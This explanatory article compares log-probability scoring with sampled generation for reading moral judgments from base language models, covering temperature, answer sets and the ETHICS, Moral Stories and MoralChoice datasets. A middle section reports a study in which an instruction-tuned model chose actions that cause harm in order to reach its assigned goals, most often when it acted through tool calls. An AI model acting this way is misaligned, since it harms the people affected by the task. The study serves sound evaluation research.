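# Measuring moral judgments in base language models: scored likelihoods and sampled answers

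## How a moral judgment is read from a base model

A language model is a computer program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of which shows people praising, blaming and excusing one another. To find out how much common moral opinion a model can reproduce, researchers usually give it short scenarios that most people judge the same way and compare the model's verdicts with people's.

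Researchers can simply ask a chatbot for a moral judgment, because it answers questions. A base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, may follow a moral question with anything that plausibly follows such a question in print. Researchers therefore either compare the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, such as "wrong" and "not wrong", or let it generate text and then classify the result. The choice of method and its details affect how much moral knowledge a base model appears to have.

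### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To produce text, software picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

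The probability of an answer that spans several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If a model gives "not" a probability of 0.2 after some prompt, and gives "wrong" a probability of 0.3 after "not", then "not wrong" has a probability of 0.06. Such products shrink quickly as tokens are added, so researchers instead add the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.69 and that of 0.01 is about −4.6, so more likely answers have scores closer to zero. In the example, −1.61 for "not" and −1.20 for "wrong" add up to −2.81.

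The temperature setting matters only when software samples text from the model. At temperature T, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Setting T to 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. When T is 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three candidate tokens become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches 0, the software picks the most likely token every time. If the most likely token in this example is "wrong", the same model produces it in about 60% of samples at T = 1 and 78% at T = 0.5.

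### Why a base model may not answer

The ETHICS test set, described below, includes the scenario "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat." A person who reads this in a survey knows to judge it, but a base model only continues the text. Most texts that start this way go on with the story, so the model will probably write something like "The dog was sick by evening" instead of a verdict. Adding "Was that wrong?" doesn't always solve the problem. One question often leads to another on a forum page, so the model may continue with "Should I tell her? Could the dog die?" and never reach a judgment.

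OpenAI documented this behavior in GPT-3, its 2020 base model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shows GPT-3's completions beside those of a successor, InstructGPT. When asked about the purpose of a list in a short computer program, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote another question about socks. When asked in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, it wrote three more story requests. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 predicts how the text would continue if it were "on a random webpage".

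InstructGPT is an instruction-tuned model, meaning a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the procedure. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to produce outputs that the second model scored highly.

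GPT-3 may have been able to answer despite its odd completions. OpenAI's researchers chose the prompts to illustrate the behavior, and they reported that GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time. They also noted that they had not prompted it into a question-answering mode. Anyone who tests a base model has to set up that mode with the prompt alone, by writing a text that a verdict would naturally continue.

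### Scoring fixed answers and sampling free ones

A prompt for the first method could be:

> I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat. Most people would call that

The prompt describes a scenario and ends where a verdict would come next. In log-probability scoring, the researcher compares the model's probabilities for fixed candidate answers, such as "wrong" and "fine", and takes the more probable one as the judgment. The model generates no text. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used a more rigid format, following the scenario with the claim "What I did was clearly wrong" and having the model label the claim true or false. Scoring always returns a verdict, even when neither answer is a likely continuation. If "wrong" has a probability of 0.002 and "fine" 0.001, with the rest spread over other words, the result is still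 "wrong".

A prompt for the second method leaves more room:

> I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat. I told my sister, and she said

In sampled generation, the model produces many continuations of a prompt, and a person or a program sorts them. "That was cruel" counts as condemnation, "dogs eat worse every day" as acquittal, and "she was late for work" as neither. The result is the share of continuations classed as condemnation and the share classed as acquittal. The researcher has to decide how to treat those classed as neither.

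For a large survey, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, sampled five or ten answers to each version of a question at a temperature of 1. They then used a chain of matching rules to assign each answer to one of two actions. Under these rules, "I would choose option A" and a bare "A" count as the same answer, as Shi and Scherrer (2024) explain in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*. The team dropped answers that fitted neither action and entered a probability of 0.5 where no valid answer remained. The method can be used on base models, but the survey has no results for them because all 28 of its models had been fine-tuned for instructions or dialogue.

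Both methods depend on an answer set, the strings that a researcher counts as expressing each possible judgment. "Wrong", "not okay" and "a terrible thing to do" are different ways of expressing one judgment, and no list of them is complete. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) regard this as the central difficulty of the whole field, because the best automatic tools for recognizing that two strings express the same idea are the models under test. Multiple-choice questions avoid the difficulty by allowing only a few answers. They also suit both methods. For *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), researchers took a multiple-choice prompt that they had used for generation, appended each answer letter in turn, and kept the letter that made the most likely text. Outside evaluators cannot always choose between the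 methods, because many companies that sell access to their models do not reveal log-probabilities (Biderman et al., 2024), which leaves only sampling.

A few-shot prompt shows the model several solved examples before the question:

> Action: I returned a lost wallet. Judgment: not wrong
>
> Action: I read my roommate's diary. Judgment: wrong
>
> Action: I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat. Judgment:

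The examples make the text's pattern clear, so one of the two answers becomes by far the most likely continuation. A researcher can then score the answers or sample them. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on the short everyday scenarios in ETHICS by giving it 32 such examples, each labeled "wrong" or "not wrong". In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), much the same team used at most five examples for a general knowledge test. Every prompt ended in "Answer:", and the team took the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's choice. A prompt with no examples is a zero-shot prompt. A question's wording, layout and answer format make up its prompt form.

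### The test sets

ETHICS contains more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, deontology (duties and their exceptions), virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote and labeled most of them, and the dataset excludes scenarios on which the labelers disagreed. The longer commonsense scenarios come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. ETHICS includes only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

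*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) collects 12,000 seven-sentence stories written by crowdworkers. Each story states a norm, a situation and a person's intention, then gives one action that respects the norm and one that breaks it, with a consequence for each. The worker who wrote the story supplied the label, and a later round of checks removed about 2,000 inadequate stories.

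The Commonsense Norm Bank holds 1.7 million crowdworker judgments on everyday situations. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues compiled it to train Delphi, a model that answers moral questions (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). They drew on earlier datasets, including Moral Stories and the commonsense part of ETHICS, so results on the Norm Bank are not independent of results on those two.

Scherrer and colleagues built MoralChoice, a survey of 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones, each offering two actions. Language models drafted most of the scenarios, and the researchers filtered them by hand. The ambiguous scenarios have no correct answer, while for the clear ones three hired annotators decided by majority vote whether one action was plainly preferable.

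Moral Scenarios is one of the 57 tasks in MMLU, the general knowledge test, and takes its material from ETHICS. Each question presents two scenarios and asks in which the narrator does something clearly wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". The four options are both, neither, only the first, and only the second. An example in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) pairs driving very fast on a racetrack with doing so in the suburbs. The model has to judge both scenarios correctly and match the two verdicts to the right letter.

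In these sets, random guessing scores 50% on questions with two answers and 25% on Moral Scenarios. It scores only 6.3% on the justice and deontology parts of ETHICS under the original scoring, which gives a model credit only when it classifies every example in a group of related ones correctly. The sets are several years old but still in use. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on ETHICS and Moral Stories.

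### What agreement with the labels shows

The labels record what particular people thought. Emelin et al. and Jiang et al. call their data descriptive, meaning that it reports moral judgments without endorsing them. The ETHICS paper more ambitiously describes testing knowledge of what should be, as opposed to what is. But the ETHICS labels come from annotators and Reddit voters, so a correct answer is a correct prediction of what those people would say.

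The group is also fairly narrow. As a check, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten crowdworkers in India relabel each short commonsense scenario in the ETHICS test data, and the majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time. They suspected that many mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings more than from culture. They had excluded divisive topics such as capital punishment from the start, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on contested questions.

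*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi work, argues that a model trained on annotators' labels can at best match a poll of the population behind the data, and should not be expected to have learned ethics itself. A base model has had no such training, but the test can show at most that its judgments match that population's. If most annotators were mistaken about some practice, the model would have to repeat their mistake to get a perfect score.

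A model that predicts moral opinion well won't necessarily behave well. *JETHICS* (2025), which introduces a Japanese dataset of this kind, warns that high performance does not guarantee a morally appropriate model. Emelin and colleagues tested both judgment and conduct. Their fine-tuned classifier, given the norm and the context, told moral actions from immoral ones with 93% accuracy. A different fine-tuned model had to write a moral action itself, and human raters scored it 0.69 out of 1 for following the norm. The comparison is loose, since the models and the measures differ. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar gap in arithmetic when they tested GPT-3 for MMLU. It completed the rule for the order of operations correctly but then gave (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. A base model's conduct can also differ from its moral knowledge because it continues whatever text it receives, so an accurate continuation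 of a cruel narrator's story will be cruel.

### What a near-chance score could mean

Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-3 predicted 60.2% of Norm Bank judgments correctly and Delphi 92.8%, and they took the difference as proof that language models need explicit moral teaching. Alizadeh and colleagues interpreted low scores differently. With a zero-shot prompt, Llama-3.1-8B, one of their four base models, scored barely above chance on a sample of the Norm Bank. They then searched, without using human labels, for the set of labels that the model could best predict from one another, and agreement with the crowdworkers rose above 80%.

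A near-chance score alone doesn't show whether a base model lacks moral knowledge or the method failed to elicit it. A model that has never picked up common moral opinion can get the same score as one that has lost track of the prompt. A high score can also mislead, because solved examples or an elaborate search may have supplied some of the knowledge that the researcher attributes to pretraining, the initial training on text prediction.

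If base models have already learned common moral opinions from pretraining, later training mostly selects among those values and brings them out, much as OpenAI argued that instruction tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Otherwise, later training has to teach those values, and the people who write the training examples and rank the model's outputs have far more influence over what it treats as right.

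## How scored likelihoods and sampled answers relate

Log-probability scoring and sampled generation use the same next-token probabilities. Scoring reads some of them directly, while sampling uses them to generate answers that a researcher can count. When the two methods give different verdicts for the same model and prompt, the cause is usually a choice the researcher made. A short derivation shows where those choices come in.

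### One sum, computed or estimated

The probability of a judgment is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it:

P(a | x) = Σₛ P(s | x)

Here x is the prompt, a is the judgment, and s runs over every string that expresses a. Scherrer and colleagues defined their measure for MoralChoice this way, and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses the same definition. Both then average the result over several wordings of each question.

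Scoring computes a few terms of this sum exactly. If the answers are single tokens, running the model once on the prompt gives all their probabilities. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, used an unusually explicit answer set. For seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, they added up the probabilities of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "justified", and subtracted those of 14 negative words, such as "unacceptable" and "wrong". These 28 words still leave out every answer that starts with a different word, such as "not okay".

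The answers whose probabilities are summed must not overlap. The probability of "wrong" as the next token already includes every continuation that begins with it, so adding "wrong and cruel" to the list would count that string twice. It also includes "wrong only if the dog got sick", which does not clearly condemn the act. Scoring only the first token treats all of these as the same answer.

Sampling at temperature 1 estimates the whole sum. Each sample expresses judgment a with probability p = P(a | x), so the share of n independent samples that express it estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.22 with 5 samples, 0.16 with 10 and 0.016 with 1,000. Scherrer and colleagues drew five or ten answers to each version of a question, so their estimate for any single version is rough. If a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.6 and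 0.4, the less likely answer will be the majority in five samples 32% of the time.

If a researcher samples at temperature 1 and counts exactly the strings that a colleague scores, their results converge as the number of samples grows. This agreement follows from arithmetic, so it is not evidence that the answer set was a good one.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a prompt ends where a verdict would come next, and the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.20, "okay" 0.05 and all other tokens together 0.75. Scorers usually renormalize by dividing each answer's probability by the total for all the answers they consider. Here that gives 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 for "wrong" and 0.05/0.25 = 0.20 for "okay".

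A colleague who draws 1,000 samples at temperature 1 will get about 200 that begin with "wrong", 50 that begin with "okay" and 750 that begin with something else. If the colleague discards the 750, about 80% of the remaining 250 begin with "wrong", as before. The standard error of that share depends on the 250, so it is √(0.8 × 0.2/250), or about 0.025.

The results depend on the settings. The table assumes that the token "a", as in "a terrible thing to do", has 0.30 of the remaining probability and that 45 other tokens have 0.01 each.

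| Procedure | "wrong" | "okay" | Neither | "wrong" as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 1, two most likely tokens only | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | undefined |

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it produces "a" and neither verdict. If no other token had a probability above 0.20, it would produce "wrong" every time. The third row shows truncation. Many text-generation programs drop unlikely tokens before sampling, keeping either a fixed number of the most likely tokens (top-k sampling) or just enough of them to reach a set total probability (top-p sampling). Either setting can remove the less likely verdict.

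Sampling requires many samples when both answers are improbable. If "wrong" has a probability of 0.002 and "fine" 0.001, then 1,000 samples will contain about three usable answers, and collecting 250 would take more than 80,000. Scoring gives both probabilities in one step.

In practice, base models give verdict words low probabilities. When Liga and colleagues ended their prompts without the word "morally", Llama-3.2-1B gave evaluative words 2% to 16% of the next-token probability. The share rose to between 31% and 63% when they put two short sentences in front, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad. Out of 1,000 samples, 20 to 160 would be usable answers without those two sentences, compared with 310 to 630 with them.

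The total also matters for scorers who subtract probabilities without renormalizing. In the worked example, the probability of "wrong" exceeds that of "okay" by 0.15. If both were ten times smaller, the difference would be only 0.015, but the ratio would still be four to one. For prompts where answer words receive little probability, Liga and colleagues therefore use the difference between the logarithms of the two sums, which depends only on their ratio.

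### Temperature and truncation

With two single-token answers, a lower temperature only makes the more likely answer look more certain. At T = 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1.

When several strings can express the same judgment, changing the temperature can change which judgment is sampled most often. Suppose the token "wrong" has a probability of 0.30, while approval is split among "fine" at 0.15, "okay" at 0.15 and "harmless" at 0.10. Among answers that use one of these four words, 57% approve at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, 62% are "wrong", and greedy decoding always produces "wrong". Lowering the temperature favors the most likely token, which may not belong to the judgment with the most total probability.

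*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) checked the predicted effect of temperature against samples. Instruction-tuned models played 100 personas and answered the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard psychological survey, on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompt told the model to begin with the rating. For five OpenAI models, the researchers used the probabilities of the six digits to calculate how the ratings should vary at any temperature. They then drew 50 answers per persona and item from the smallest models at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The samples agreed well with the calculations.

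That test was close to ideal, because six digits cover nearly every possible answer and the rating comes first. The scored probabilities were still truncated, because OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens. The team gave any missing digit the lowest log-probability on the list, which slightly overstated its probability.

The test also showed that lowering the temperature made a persona's repeated answers to the same question much more uniform, but changed the differences between personas only moderately. If a researcher samples at a temperature near zero and finds stable moral judgments, part of that stability comes from the temperature setting.

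The two methods can also differ at temperature 1, because scoring typically takes the more probable answer as the model's verdict, whereas a single sample is sometimes the less probable one. If a model assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on every question in a test, scoring would give an accuracy of 100% and sampling about 60%.

In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) looked for such a gap in a test that asks models to pick the moral of a fable from five options. They ran the test three times on 100 fables at temperature 1 and compared the sampled answer letter with the most probable letter in the same run. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% by sampling and 71.0% by log-probabilities, and GPT-4o scored 83.0% and 81.5%. These small differences suggest that both instruction-tuned models put most of their probability on one letter for most fables. A base model with more evenly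 spread probabilities could show a larger gap.

### Discarded and misclassified answers

Discarding unclear samples is harmless only if they would have split the same way as the rest. In the worked example, suppose that 300 of the 750 discarded texts contain acquittals of the narrator that the matching rules miss, such as "no big deal", and the other 450 contain no judgment. Condemnations then make up 200 of 550 verdicts, or 36%, instead of 80%. Scoring "wrong" against "okay" also gives 0.80, so it would not reveal the mistake. The only remedy is to add the missing phrases to the answer set, and sampled texts are a good place to find them.

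Researchers can at least report how many answers they discarded. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) divides sampled responses into those that choose a harmful action, those that refuse it and those that do neither. The overall rate of harmful choices is the share of responses that reach either decision multiplied by the share of those decisions that are harmful, so a low rate can come from either factor.

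One study tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on 94 scenarios in which achieving its assigned goal would require causing harm. When the model had to answer with one of two labels, the probability of the harmful choice was 0.375. When it described its next action in a sentence, 47.8% of responses were harmful, and when it had to call a software tool, 73.8% were. Undecided responses explain little of this difference, since 91.7% of the sentences and 86.9% of the tool calls reached a decision. Among responses that did, 52.1% of sentences and 84.9% of tool calls were harmful, so the response format changed the choice itself.

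The opposite happened in a simulated mailbox, where the model had to find the relevant facts by opening messages. The model reached neither decision in 84% of runs, and roughly one in six of the rest ended in harm. The low overall harm rate of 2.8% is therefore not evidence of a strong tendency to refuse.

Drawing more samples doesn't reduce the error caused by misclassifying answers. If a classifier mistakes each verdict for its opposite 10% of the time, a true share of 80% condemnation becomes 74%. Some common classifiers make far more errors. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared ways of extracting the chosen option from written answers to opinion questions. Searching the text for an option letter found the right one 55% of the time, while a language model they had trained on hand-labeled answers found it 99% of the time.

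### Text before the verdict

A sampled text may contain a good deal of writing before it reaches a verdict. Call that writing r. The probability of judgment a is then a sum over everything the model might write first:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) P(a | x, r)

Suppose the model continues the story of the dog and the expired meat in one of two ways, each half the time. If it writes that the meat was only a day past its date, it then condemns the narrator with probability 0.2. If it writes that the dog was sick all night, it then condemns the narrator with probability 0.9. The overall probability of condemnation is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55.

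Scoring an immediate answer measures the probability of the verdict when r is empty. In this example that probability could be 0.8 or 0.3, because the other terms do not determine it. For a base model, the immediate score is the model's prediction of what follows in texts that pass judgment at once, and the people who write such texts may judge differently from those who consider the circumstances first. The two numbers measure different things, and neither is the model's true opinion, so a researcher has to decide which one the study is about.

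A researcher can also combine the two methods by sampling the preceding text r, scoring the verdict after each sample, and averaging the scores. This estimates the same sum with less noise, because only r is sampled. In the dog example, it would need about half as many samples for the same precision as sampling the verdicts too.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five chat models which of two moral violations was worse. They switched off the models' reasoning modes and took the probabilities from the first token. This gave them a probability for every choice without repeated queries, so they could check each set of choices for consistency instead of pooling the answers. They acknowledge the limitation that they measured each choice at one point, before any reasoning, and cite studies in which models that could elaborate first came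 to different conclusions.

Text that follows the verdict seems to cause less trouble. In another part of their study, Jaipersaud and Creager inserted an answer token into the transcript and then asked the model to act by calling a tool. Across 252 conflicts and 12,600 responses, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after a token for the harmful option and about 3% of the time after a token for refusal. The probability of the first token therefore predicted the action almost perfectly in this setup, where the verdict came first and the action had to be one of two tool calls.

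### First-token scores compared with written answers

Multiple-choice tests made it easy to compare the methods on a large scale, because a researcher can score the option letters as the first token of the answer and then let the model write its answer out. In early 2024, Wang and colleagues did this with six instruction-tuned models and 414 questions about public issues from American opinion surveys. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, and each time compared the highest-scoring letter with the option the model chose in its written answer, generated by greedy decoding.

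Scored and sampled answers disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Many sampled answers began with a phrase such as "Sure!" and named the option later. Others refused to choose, as the smallest model did on 51.4% of the questions. Higher temperatures reduced mismatches and refusals but made the answers less consistent.

One of their results comes from Moral Scenarios, a moral judgment task in MMLU, on which the smallest Llama 2 model refused every question. Its written answers earned no credit, but its first-token probabilities still produced a letter for each question. A researcher would need the text to see that the model declines to answer and the probabilities to see how it ranks the options.

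A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found mismatches between first-token and written answers on MMLU, ranging from 10.2% for a Mistral model to 56.8% for Gemma-7B-Instruct. Gemma scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer, whereas Mistral scored 53.2% and 53.6%. The mismatches were partly due to formatting, because Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:" and the Llama 2 models began with a space, so the first token had nothing to do with the choice. Reading a later token helped slightly. Written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the team introduced typos or reordered the options, except for Mistral, where the two methods were about equally stable.

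These models are now old, and a later study found a simple remedy, which is to write the beginning of the model's answer for it. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) started the answer by default with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and scored the letters that could come next. This opening keeps the model from starting with a phrase like "I believe", and makes it less likely that "A" begins a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C" rather than naming an option.

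The experiments covered eight instruction-tuned models and 14 datasets, including Moral Stories. Scoring answers after a prefix raised accuracy on Moral Stories for seven of the eight models, from 87.0% to 93.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.4% to 93.2% for Phi-4, but lowered it from 77.5% to 64.3% for Gemma-7B. On three other datasets where the models also answered freely, scoring after a prefix was often at least as accurate as the free answers.

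The study also found that scores can identify the correct answer even when the model is unlikely to produce a valid one. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the most probable first token of Llama-3.1-8B was a valid option only 2.4% of the time without the prefix, but ranking the option letters against one another gave the correct answer 97.1% of the time. This ranking was not reliable for Gemma-2-9B, which got 31.8% of the same questions right without the prefix and 98.3% with it.

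### Why base models may behave differently

All of these mismatch studies used instruction-tuned models, and much of what they found comes from that tuning. Developers train chat models to open politely and to decline sensitive questions. A base model has had no such training, and a few-shot prompt that ends in "Judgment:" makes one of the answers its most likely continuation. Cappelletti and colleagues had to insert a prefix into a chat model's reply, but a base model's prompt normally includes one.

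Wang and colleagues accept ranking the options by score for models such as GPT-3, because they think such models follow instructions too poorly for their completions to be interpretable. They object to this method for models that can answer in words.

Base models can still produce mismatches by continuing the story or adding another question. To calculate how large the disagreement could be, let m be the total probability the model gives the answer words as the next token, and let p be the renormalized score of "wrong". If an immediate answer word counts as the verdict, the probability that a sampled text condemns the narrator is at least m × p and at most m × p + (1 − m). If m is 0.95 and p is 0.8, this probability is between 0.76 and 0.81, so the two methods differ by at most 0.04. If m is 0.25, as in the worked example, and p is still 0.8, it can be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.95. Reporting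 m alongside the score would show readers how far the two methods could disagree.

### Thirty answers in one text, and stated percentages

Repeated sampling means running the same prompt many times, starting afresh each time. If a model instead writes 30 answers in a row in a single run, each answer depends on the ones before it, so the answers are not independent and the formula for the standard error doesn't apply. For example, after writing "wrong" five times, a model may become more likely to write "okay". Asking what percentage of people would call an action wrong is also different from repeated sampling, because the model then makes a claim about people instead of giving its own verdict.

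Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared log-probabilities with both of these procedures. In a preliminary test, they told a model the odds of a biased coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to the heads and tails tokens were far from the odds it was given. The results were much closer when the model wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the odds directly.

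They then asked instruction-tuned models to reproduce how groups of people had answered survey questions on politics, values and books. They measured the error as total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. GPT-4's error was 0.550 when measured from its log-probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote 30 answers in one text, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. Assuming that every option was equally popular gave an error of 0.363, smaller than the error from log-probabilities. The log-probabilities did badly mainly because they were overconfident, with nearly all the probability on one or two options. Recalculating GPT-4's probabilities at a different temperature cut the error to 0.273, but the same correction barely helped Llama 3 70B.

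The derivation above implies that repeated sampling at temperature 1 should share the faults of the log-probabilities. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models to rate 144 scenarios from extremely immoral to extremely moral, and compared the answers with those of 727 people in the United States. The models' ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.93 to 0.97. But drawing 500 samples per scenario was among the worst ways to estimate how much people disagreed. Asking the models for the mean and standard deviation of human ratings generally worked better. Asking for the percentage of people at each point of the scale worked well for GPT-5, but failed for GPT-3.5 and for Qwen-3-32B, which gave usable percentages for only 81 scenarios.

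Both teams were trying to predict the spread of opinion in a population, so their results don't count against log-probabilities as a measure of a model's own verdict. Neither team tested base models. Meister and colleagues note that models trained with human feedback are especially prone to concentrating probability on a few answers, so a base model's probabilities may be closer to the range of human opinion. To get a stated percentage from a base model, a researcher would have to write something like a survey report that breaks off just before the number.

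## Scoring the action, the verdict or the answer to a question

Adding up the probabilities of strings to measure a judgment only makes sense if the strings express one. Researchers have scored actions, verdicts and answers to questions, but a description of an action doesn't express a judgment. For example, in a story from Moral Stories, Todd is with his friends and wants to go out to a bar when his parents call. In one ending he answers, tells them he'll call later and goes to the bar. In the other he ignores the call and goes. The story's norm is that it is hurtful not to answer a parent's phone calls.

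| Text whose probability counts | Example, with the scored words in bold | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| An action | Todd wants to go out to a bar. **Todd ignores the call** / **Todd answers the call** | The next event in a story |
| A verdict | Ignoring the call is **wrong** / **fine** | A writer's opinion of the act |
| An answer | Should Todd ignore the call? Answer: **No** / **Yes** | The reply to a question |

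A researcher can score or sample an action, a verdict or an answer to a question, so the choice among these three is separate from the choice between scoring and sampling. It can also affect the result much more than the choice of method does.

### What the probability of an action depends on

A base model that gives "Todd ignores the call" a high probability is predicting what happens next. If most people who write about a young man on his way to a bar have him ignore his parents, an accurate model will give that ending a higher probability. The same model may also predict that the parents will be hurt and that readers will disapprove.

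Research on grammar helps to make the problem precise. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a sentence s as

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

where the sum runs over every message m that a writer might want to convey, and g records whether the writer expresses it grammatically. "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" convey nearly the same message, so P(m) drops out when a researcher compares them, leaving the probability of the grammatical error. When the messages differ, P(m) can outweigh the grammar. GPT-2, an early base model, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon.

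Todd's two endings are both grammatical, and they convey different messages. If errors are rare and each message has only one grammatical form, as the framework assumes for simplicity, comparing them gives

log P(s₁) − log P(s₂) ≈ log P(m₁) − log P(m₂)

The right-hand side measures how much more likely people are to write about one event than the other. Whether an action is right or wrong affects this quantity only by affecting what people write.

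People often write about wrongdoing. *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) found "murdered" 2.8 million times in about a trillion words of web text, compared with 725,000 times for "breathed" and 610,000 for "hugged". "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) gives the usual explanation, that writers and readers already share most everyday knowledge and so have little reason to write it down. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that pretrained models partly corrected for what people leave unsaid but still tended to overestimate rare events.

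Sentence probabilities are a good measure of plausibility, which is much closer to what they represent than moral judgment is. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, scored pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The 7-billion-parameter base version of Mistral gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability 82% of the time, and 95% of the time when the implausible sentence was impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher".

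### Histoires Morales

The same technique fails to separate moral from immoral actions. *HISTOIRESMORALES* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025) translated Moral Stories into French and tested models in both languages. Four French annotators reviewed a sample of 500 stories and rejected 1% of the labels for moral actions and 4.2% of those for immoral ones.

For the likelihood test, the researchers gave the model the norm, the situation and the character's intention, then compared the probabilities of the two actions. For the choice test, they put the same material in a prompt that listed the actions as Option 1 and Option 2 and included the question "Which option would you choose in this scenario?" They sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.3, averaged five runs, and made sure the order of the options did not affect the result. The table gives the percentage of English stories in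 which the moral action had the higher probability, for the likelihood test, or was chosen, for the choice test.

| Test | Base Mistral | Instruction-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the action | 49.68% | 51.16% |
| Choice between options, norm stated | not reported | 93.78% |
| Choice between options, norm left out | not reported | 91.69% |

With 12,000 stories, the standard error of a 50% score is about half a percentage point, so the base model's likelihoods are no better than chance, and the tuned model's are barely better. Results changed little in other versions of the likelihood test, which covered both languages, several ways of adjusting for length, and a second, smaller model called Croissant. The moral action was the more likely one in 44% to 58% of stories across these versions.

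The result is more striking because each text opened with the norm, such as "It's hurtful to not answer a parent's phone calls", which a reader might expect to make the considerate ending more likely. But a story that opens with a rule may well be about someone who breaks it.

The same tuned model, given the same stories with the norm stated, scored 51% by likelihood and 94% by choice, so the likelihood score understated what it could do. Sampling explains little of the gap, since at a temperature of 0.3 the software mostly picks the more likely option. The choice test also shows the model both actions side by side, asks for a decision, and takes an option label as the answer. The study doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Stating the norm added only two percentage points, so the tuned model rarely needed to be told the rule.

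Leteno and colleagues report no choice result for base Mistral. Its 49.68% and the tuned model's 93.78% come from different tests, so comparing them would not show how much moral knowledge instruction tuning added. The choice test also may not work on every model. When the researchers tried it on the chat version of Croissant, the model wrote continuations instead of choosing, whatever the wording. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the moral action in 97.92% of English stories with the norm stated, but that figure excludes the stories on which it refused to answer, an average of 29 per run.

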